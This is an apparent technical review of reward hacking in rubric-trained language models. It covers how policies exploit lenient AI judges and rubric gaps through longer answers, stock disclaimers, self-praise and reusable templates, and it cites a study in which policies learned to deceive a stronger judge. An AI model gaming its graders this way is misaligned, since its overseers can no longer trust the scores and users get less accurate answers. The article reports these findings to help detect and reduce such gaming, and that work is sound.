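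The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in its table give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. A developer watching only the training reward would have kept training the weak-judge policy for 250 steps while it got worse.

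### Three ways the judge goes wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge made the mistake. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error.

One criterion can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to say that in pregnancy plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases in volume more than red cells do, which dilutes the blood. The criterion comes from the study, but the answers below are invented.

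| Kind of error | Share of false credits | An answer the judge wrongly accepts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do." | That this dilutes the blood |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." | The explanation, which the judge filled in for itself |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." | Any comparison of plasma with red cells |

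The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Developers can therefore look for risky criteria before a run starts. The most common specific failure, at 32.9%, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The grading prompt already told the judge to refuse credit unless every part was met, so an instruction alone doesn't prevent this.

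The sorting assumes the judge was wrong, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to explain why the judge had been fooled. This gave GPT-5.4 little opportunity to report that the judge was right and the panel wrong.

### Step two: good marks for worse answers

The strong judge largely eliminated false credit, so the researchers could study the problems that remained. They compared the medical policy's answers at the end of its run with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel compared each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, each panel member saw the two answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

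The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without it. The paper's table of counts gives 86.3% and 82.2% because it leaves out prompts on which either comparison was a tie. On 304 of the remaining 432 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
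|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel members gave the trained model higher marks for completeness and lower marks for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This is a rubric gap, because the policy improved on what the rubric scored and got worse on what it didn't. A better judge only partly fixes this. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons judged without a rubric.

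The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably made the difference look larger. The panel had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes almost exactly the trained model's main fault. A panel asked only which answer it preferred might have judged the longer one less harshly.

### What the rubrics paid for

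Mahmoud and colleagues then had a model sort the 12,956 criteria for those 500 prompts into two types. An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something, such as a fact or a piece of advice, and an *absence criterion* by avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
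|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
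| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which more than doubled, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. A stock sentence at the end of an answer can meet a criterion for disclaimers even if the rest of the answer is unsafe.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in the run, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not affect the results. When an answer met more presence criteria than usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more false ones (0.20). Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met,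 so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

These results are correlational, because length, claims and rubric credit all changed during the same run, along with many other things about the policy. The researchers did not test whether a policy trained on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria would keep its answers short and accurate. They name that as the next experiment.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations, the effect was much weaker. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the panel's two verdicts agreed on 58.5% of prompts instead of 27.8%. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on absence criteria, and the paper suggests that this better balance explains the smaller effect. The balance can explain only part of the difference, because this policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. It affects the marks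 given with a rubric but can't affect the ratings given without one. A more likely reason for the smaller drop in ratings is that answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 during training, while the panel rated its HealthBench answers slightly worse overall than the original's. A rubric test can therefore miss this problem even when the rubrics were written by experts and were not used to train the policy.

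### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Panel grading is expensive. If each call covers a whole rubric, grading 300 answers with three models at 20 checkpoints takes 18,000 calls. The paper proposes a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric.

1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of the 300 test prompts.
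2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so it is zero for a certain token and increasingly negative for unlikely ones.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answer with the rubric removed, so that the policy sees only the user's prompt.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and take the mean over all the answers.

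Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two thirds as probable without the rubric, since exp(−0.4) is 0.67. If the gap later shrinks to −0.2, the policy has moved closer to writing the same answers without the rubric as with it. If the gap then widens to −0.3, the policy is moving away from those answers again, even if the training reward is still rising.

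The answers written with the rubric make a good target because the panel scored them much higher than those written without it. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could see them and 0.25 when it couldn't, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without them above 0.38. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so a shrinking gap doesn't come from the target getting worse.

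In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then stalled or widened. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best point, whereas the training reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. The rule is to keep the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero, and to stop training once the gap has clearly stopped shrinking.

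The paper reports that on the medical runs with 7B, 14B and 32B policies, using this rule gave panel scores at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while picking the checkpoint with the highest training reward gave scores 0.45% to 1.81% below. The benefit is small because the panel's score mostly flattened in these runs rather than collapsing. In the 7B run it was almost identical at steps 250 and 350, so it means little that both measures pointed to step 250.

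The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric omits something important. A policy closes the gap by writing more like a model that can see the rubric, including its emphasis on coverage. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### How well the findings hold up

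The reference throughout is a panel of models, which may share blind spots with the judges it checks. The researchers ran each setting once, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs. They could vary a lot. *Checking the Checkers* describes a maths experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten repeated runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The policies were also small, and the researchers tried the 14B and 32B versions only with the weak medical judge.

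Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in different models. They are a separate team from RubricArmor's but also work at Scale AI, so the result isn't fully independent. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to prompts from outside the training set. In the 8B medical run, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

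At step 600 of their 8B medical run, 41.5% of all graded criteria got credit from GPT-4o-mini but not from Claude, while 2.5% got credit only from Claude. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, was also lower than in runs that resisted hacking better.

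The strongest independent support is the CHERRL experiment by Wang and colleagues. A smaller check in *Autorubric* supports the same conclusion. On 81 test prompts, the judge used in training rated 21 answers perfect before training and 30 after it, while another judge rated 25 perfect before and 26 after. The second judge graded a new set of answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

A stronger judge may not help much. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies, each once with a 3B judge and once with a 20B judge, and scored them with GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of judge made almost no difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 0.260 and 0.261 on HealthBench with yes-or-no verdicts. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.158 with the larger judge and 0.140 with the smaller one. The policies' small size doesn't explain the weak effect, because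 the 1.7B policies in Yang and colleagues' runs had the most false credit of all. Zhang and colleagues report only final scores, so their results don't show whether a policy was better earlier in its run.

*QUBRIC* (2026) reports that a 32B judge did about as well as a 235B judge and a leading commercial one, and that the commercial judge rewarded longer answers. Xie and colleagues trained a better policy with a probe on a 1.7B model than with an 8B judge. These results fit the agreement table above, where GPT-OSS-20B nearly matched much larger models. They suggest choosing a judge for how accurately it applies the rubric, whatever its size. They are also consistent with the finding that a judge with many false credits is dangerous.

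All these studies use a model to decide which answers are better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained with small reasoning judges also learned to deceive the stronger reference judge. A high score from a reference judge therefore doesn't prove that the answers are good, and only people reading them can determine whether they are.

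### What to log during a run

Yang and colleagues logged four numbers: the stronger judge's score, its distance from the training judge's score on the same answers, the share of criteria that only the training judge credits, and the training reward on the full rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is why they used it only at checkpoints. A developer who also wants to catch a rubric gap needs a few more measurements:

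- a comparison of the current answers with the original model's, by judges who don't see the rubric;
- the share of presence criteria and of absence criteria that the answers meet;
- the average length of the answers, and how many reach the length limit;
- the self-internalisation gap, if the panel is too expensive to run often.

The prompts for these checks should stay the same throughout the run and should not appear in training. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern.

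| Pattern in the logs | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges' scores rise, and judges without the rubric prefer the new answers | The answers are improving | Read a sample anyway |
| The training judge scores higher than the stronger one by a steady amount | The training judge is lenient, but the policy isn't exploiting it more | Whether the distance starts to grow |
| The training reward rises while the stronger judge's score flattens or falls | Judge exploitation | The newly credited criteria, sorted by the three kinds of error |
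| Both judges' scores rise, but judges without the rubric prefer the original | A rubric gap | Which quality fell, and whether any criterion scores it |
| Presence criteria improve, absence criteria don't, and answers keep getting longer | An early sign of a rubric gap | The number of false claims per answer |
| The self-internalisation gap stops shrinking while the training reward rises | The policy has stopped learning the rubric, probably because of judge exploitation | The stronger judge's score at nearby checkpoints |
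| Answers to different prompts start to share the same headings and phrases | The policy has found a template that earns credit everywhere | Which criteria the template meets |

A single bad checkpoint isn't enough to act on, because scores vary from checkpoint to checkpoint. By the time a decline is clear, the best version of the policy may be a hundred steps back, so developers need to save checkpoints often enough to return to it.

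## Changing the rubric, the judge or the training to limit gaming

Developers can recover the best version of a policy by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but more training on the same reward will probably lead to the same decline. To train for longer, they have to change the rubric, the judge, or the way training uses the reward. A rubric gap closes only if the reward starts to cover the missing quality. Judge exploitation also shrinks if the judge becomes harder to fool or if each trick gains less reward.

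### Adding criteria against known tricks

The simplest change is to write a criterion against a trick the policy already uses. Moonshot AI did this for K2, and the appendix of its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) lists two "prescriptive" rubrics:

- an answer must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!";
- an answer must not contain any sentence explaining why it is good or how it meets the request.

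Both habits can please a judge without helping the reader, and self-praise was the most damaging of the habits tested in CHERRL.

Moonshot AI admits that its rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they also penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and K2's core rubrics favour a single clear recommendation. The rules against gaming have therefore opened a new rubric gap, because answers now lose marks for honest doubt. In medicine that could do more harm than the flattery did. The appendix gives no measurements of the rules' benefit or this side effect.

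Other developers apply the same idea more widely. According to Yang and colleagues, AdvancedIF, a project on instruction following, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known faults, which somebody has to write. Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors, a method from 2025, uses veto criteria, which cancel the credit from all other criteria and so have the same weaknesses as the hard gates described earlier.

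A negative criterion also has to describe the bad behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model labels a video clip and justifies the label. "The justification should not merely restate the label" is a bad negative criterion because a good answer matches it and so loses points. The corrected version starts "Restates the chosen label as its own justification". Even well-worded negative criteria need testing with the chosen judge, since adding negative criteria lowered RubricHub's HealthBench score by 3 points.

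Rubrics often fail to discourage long answers, and a length penalty is a simple remedy. *Judging the Judges* reports that a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge wrote answers averaging 3,869 characters. With a length penalty, the average fell to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut answers off at about 1,024 tokens, which favours short ones, so the penalty may not have improved the answers, though it seems to have done no harm.

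All of these additions cost little, but they cover only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

Some developers let a model revise the rubric as the policy's answers change. In online rubric elicitation, a model compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy has started to end every letter with "I hope this thorough letter meets your needs" and the reference model hasn't, the comparison can produce a criterion against that ending. DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports, was trained with criteria chosen for how well they distinguished between the policy's current answers.

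Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, argue that such methods look only at the latest answers and forget what earlier revisions did. Their system keeps a record of the whole run:

1. A model reads each answer with the current rubric and, where there is one, the correct answer. It reports signs of gaming, flaws in the rubric and what the policy should learn next.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, summarises these reports for the current step.
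3. The system retrieves the summaries of the last four steps and searches its records for similar problems earlier in the run.
4. GPT-5.1 then adds, rewords, splits, merges, deletes or reweights criteria, or leaves the rubric alone.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps with one rubric shared by all prompts in a subject, and compared four ways of using it.

| Rubric during training | GPQA-Diamond (answer key) | HealthBench | WritingBench |
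|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Rewritten using only the latest answers | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final rubric from an AMARIS run, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Rewritten throughout, with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Training with the frozen final rubric produced nearly the whole gain, and rewriting the rubric from the latest answers added almost nothing. This suggests that a convenient procedure is to improve the rubric during one run, have a person check it, and train again with the rubric fixed. The gains are modest, since 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is between four and five questions. The main results are test scores, so they don't show whether the policy gamed the reward less or simply learned from better criteria.

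In another experiment, though, reusing the final rubrics gave worse results than using the original ones. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and revised the prompt-specific rubrics between stages of training. The policy scored 13.02 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. A new policy trained with the final rubrics scored 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary training with the original rubrics. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria aimed at late-stage mistakes teach less to a policy that hasn't reached that stage. AMARIS's shared rubric may have transferred better because it was more general. Both experiments used one training run per setting, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

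The main objection to rewriting the rubric during training is that rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 may mean better answers or an easier rubric. GRPO can still compare answers in the same group, because they get the same rubric. To track progress across steps, developers can also score saved checkpoints against a fixed rubric.

A rewritten rubric can also drift towards whatever the policy already does. To guard against this, Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it makes the judge agree more with a panel of stronger models on held-out answers, and a separate check finds that the requirement is unchanged. One of their examples replaces "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to meet with a vague remark.

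Rewriting the rubric can address both gaps in the rubric and exploitation of the judge, but it takes the most compute of the remedies in this section. AMARIS used about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over the run. Its analysis added about 5% to the training time when it ran alongside training, and 92% when training had to wait for it.

### Asking the judge for evidence

Fan and Yoon also tested how often judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the remaining credit may have been deserved if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, but the result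 is still worrying for judges used in training. Developers can run this test on a judge before using it.

To limit gaming, MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion and uses the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there at all, and whether the evidence supports it. Removing these checks, along with a similar limit on the whole answer's reward, lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by only 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm, scored 13.28 without any of MetaRubric's changes, slightly more than the full method.

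### Exact checks for single criteria

A judge can't be talked into crediting a wrong number if a program does the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which comes from Huawei, applies this to one criterion at a time in questions about images:

1. The model that writes the rubric marks each criterion that a program can check, such as a time, a number or the position of an object, and records the correct value.
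2. During training, another model reads the answer and copies out the value it gives. This model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake.
3. A program compares the two values.
4. A judge marks the remaining criteria without seeing the image. If it could see the image, it might work out the answer for itself and credit a response that never gave it.

The value has to come directly from the answer. If the model in the second step could return "true" for a criterion such as "correctly describes the man's hat", it would be acting as a judge again, and the program would only be checking the model's judgment.

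The researchers tested the reward on ordinary answers and on 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary answers and how often three kinds of bad answer got undeserved credit.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program, judge only | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
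| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

All four set-ups look equally good on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would have no reason to prefer one. The exact checks reduce false credit but still leave a lot of it, partly because a model still has to find the value in the answer.

Policies trained with the rubric method also did better. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 73.5 on 15 tests before training. After training on each of three datasets, it averaged 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward was only an exact check of the final answer, and 77.7 to 78.2 with the rubric method. This comparison shows the benefit of adding a rubric to an exact check, but not how much the exact checks within the rubric contributed, because no policy was trained on the same rubric with a judge alone. The researchers also chose which checkpoint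 to report by its score on the same 15 tests, which inflates both methods' results.

About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data had a value that a program could check. The share will be much lower for writing or advice, but a program can also check a dose, a date or a legal time limit.

A related method ties the judge's score to an exact check of the final answer. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) uses it for medical questions. A well-rated explanation gets a bonus if the final answer is correct and a penalty if it isn't, so the policy isn't rewarded for a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion.

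### Two judges and their disagreements

If two judges rarely make the same mistake, their disagreement shows where a reward is unreliable. *Judging the Judges* describes a method called RaRE, which uses this during training:

1. Two judges read the whole rubric and rate the answer from 1 to 5. The method uses the probability that each judge gives to every rating, and not just the rating it chose.
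2. It calculates each judge's average rating and the variance around it. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), so an undecided judge counts for less.
3. The reward is the weighted average of the two ratings, divided by 5.
4. If the judges' ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the answer gets the average reward of its group instead. Its advantage is then zero, and training ignores it.

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its average rating is 4.1, with a variance of 0.09 and a weight of 0.92. The other judge gives 50% each to a 2 and a 4, so its average is 3, with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The averages differ by 1.1, just under the limit, so the answer stays in training with a reward of 0.74.

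The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in the best pair, also graded the HealthBench test, so the researchers regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from another model family.

| Judge or judges in training | Test graded by GPT-4o-mini | Test graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
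| Both, using RaRE | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3 points under the outside grader, while RaRE's policy lost about 1, as one would expect if RaRE reduced judge exploitation. A plain average of two judges doesn't have the same benefit. The policy trained with the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.7, between the 29.6 and 33.8 of the policies trained with each judge alone.

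In a later set of runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RaRE removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the removed answers higher than DeepSeek had. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. RaRE therefore works largely by discarding answers that the lenient judge overrated. It doesn't penalise those answers, so the policy loses nothing by fooling one judge. RaRE can also discard an answer in which only one judge has detected a real danger.

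The gain may be smaller than it appears. On the half of the HealthBench prompts that the researchers used to choose the limit on disagreement, the score was 0.365 at the chosen limit, 0.337 at a slightly looser one and 0.235 at a slightly stricter one. Such jumps suggest that results vary a lot from run to run. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers trained five policies per setting, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the worst gaming to appear.

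The two judges cost $4.46 for the run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o as a single judge, and the policy trained with GPT-4o scored lower. RaRE needs access to the judges' probabilities, which some providers don't give. It doesn't help with gaps in the rubric, because both judges use the same one.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A model gains most from a trick when the criterion it exploits counts toward every reward. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. All 16 answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Tests use the full rubric. The change takes one line of code and no extra judge calls, because the judge can still score the whole rubric.

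The idea comes from dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 10 points. Answer A gets its whole lead from one criterion, while answer B leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but A's is always 0 or 10, while B's is usually between 3 and 7. The training signal is therefore much noisier for a trick that exploits a single criterion than for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven explanation.

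They tested dropout in the two-judge set-up described earlier, in which GPT-4o-mini supplies the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only checks the results. They looked at whether the two judges' scores diverged during training and ignored the size of the gap, because a fixed bias in either judge could explain it. The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, after gaming has usually begun.

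| Policy and test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Criteria dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak scores were close, at 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine and 67.5 and 69.8 in science. In the medical runs, the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited fell from 40.4% to 37.2%, so most of the false credit remained.

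The gains in medicine are less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues repeated only one medical setting, the 4B policy with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, which eliminated the 3-point gain. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped in all six comparisons.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, also did worse than an unchanged rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. They tested a simplified version of that method, so the result isn't conclusive.

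Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups. This raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the 4B medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

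Dropout targets judge exploitation. It can't close a rubric gap, because no random selection of criteria contains one that nobody wrote.

### Training without a judge

A policy can't exploit a judge that takes no part in training. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, build on the finding described earlier that a model scores far higher when it can see the rubric. Their method trains the policy to write as if it had seen the rubric:

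1. The policy reads only the user's prompt and writes one answer.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the prompt, the rubric and the policy's answer. At each token, it gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token.
3. Training moves the policy's own probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

Each token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives one reward to the whole answer. The idea is similar to the self-internalisation gap described earlier, which compares a policy's probabilities with and without the rubric. Several Scale AI researchers worked on both.

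The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on four small models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge and GPT-5.4 to grade the tests. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Each method did better on some models, so overall they performed about equally. GRPO needed 80 judge calls per prompt, or about a million for the medical run, while self-distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO scored higher in science (39.2 against 35.9) but only matched self-distillation in medicine.

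Self-distillation still suffers from rubric gaps. An AI check of the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers shows why.

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |

By these figures, false claims per answer rose from about 5 to 17 with GRPO and to 9 with self-distillation. Self-distillation, which removes the judge, led to about half as many false claims as GRPO, but the policy still learned from a rubric that mostly rewards coverage, and its answers became longer and less accurate.

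The method can only teach a policy what the starting model can already do when it sees the rubric. In medicine, the trained policy gained about a fifth of the improvement that the starting model got from seeing the rubric. Developers can measure that improvement before training by having the starting model answer a sample of prompts with and without the rubric. If the improvement is small, the policy can learn little from this method. For models that reason before answering, the researchers train only on the final answer, because the frozen copy sometimes mentions the rubric in its reasoning.

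### How far to trust these tests

Most of the policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest was a 30-billion-parameter image model. A larger policy may game the reward in subtler ways, and nobody has shown that using a random half of a rubric or a second cheap judge would limit this. Conclusions about cost may also change with larger policies, because the judge's price matters less when the policy is expensive to run.

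An AI judge also grades most of these tests, and it has the blind spots described earlier. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem, and on one of them, GPQA-Diamond, the gains were between half a point and a little over two points. The larger improvements come from tests that a model graded.

The judges, prompts and lengths of training also differed from one remedy's tests to the next, so the remedies' gains can't be ranked against each other. Nobody knows whether using the remedies together would give the sum of their separate gains.

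### An order for trying the remedies

The order below puts first the remedies that are cheap, easy to inspect and able to close a rubric gap.

1. **Keep the best checkpoint.** Dropout barely raised the peak in medicine, so stopping in time may capture most of the available gain there. It costs only the checks that a careful run needs anyway.
2. **Fix the criteria.** Add the missing qualities, split compound criteria, penalise tricks seen in the logs, and set a length penalty if answers keep growing. If the rubric leaves out accuracy, a better judge will only apply the wrong standard more faithfully. Repairing the rubric before training is better still, but the policy's own answers reveal faults that nobody predicted.
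3. **Move criteria to exact checks.** A program can't be swayed by tone or length, and its verdicts are easy to audit.
4. **Test the judge and replace it if it fails.** The deletion test takes an afternoon. A more accurate single judge is simpler to run and debug than two weak ones.
5. **Add dropout of 30% to 50%.** The evidence is mixed, but the change is nearly free and easy to undo. It comes after the repairs because it can hide the symptoms of a bad criterion without removing it.
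6. **Add a second judge.** This pays when the two judges come from different families and often disagree. A developer should check a sample of the discarded answers for real dangers that only one judge noticed.
7. **Rewrite the rubric with a model.** The safest version makes the changes between runs, with a person approving them, so that each run has a fixed standard. Rewriting during a run comes last because it costs the most and makes the training reward hardest to interpret.

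Self-distillation replaces the judge, so it doesn't fit into this sequence. It is worth trying early if judge calls are too expensive or no affordable judge passes the deletion test, provided the starting model does much better when it can see the rubric.

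## Testing the finished model with people and fresh judges

Even after these remedies, a trained model's higher rubric score could come from better answers, or from the model exploiting the judge or gaps in the rubric. A benchmark that an AI judge grades in much the same way, such as HealthBench, doesn't show which. In the medical runs described earlier, the HealthBench score rose while judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly worse.

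### An acceptance test

The test below changes the things the policy could have adapted to during training, and it leaves the final decision to people.

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in training, in tuning the rubrics or in choosing the checkpoint. Write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
2. Have judges from at least two model families, other than those of the policy and the training judge, score the old and new models' answers with the rubric. Report each judge separately, because an average can hide one that disagrees.
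3. Ask the same judges which answer is better without showing them the rubric. Show each pair in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first.
4. Run exact checks on whatever a program can check, including known answers, length and the number of answers that got no score.
5. Have experts compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Ask about separate qualities as well as the overall preference.

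The new model passes if experts prefer it by the margin fixed in advance and its results on the exact checks haven't got worse. If the judges disagree with the experts, the experts' verdict counts, and the disagreement can show what to fix in the rubric.

The fourth step can catch a collapse that judges miss. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents. The rewards were word-matching measures, not rubrics, but the result applies to any proxy reward. The models learned to copy passages from the documents. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, their accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the starting model. A judge with no answer key would rate the copied text as highly faithful to its source. One automatic measure of faithfulness also returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models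 that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the starting model's, so its average left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

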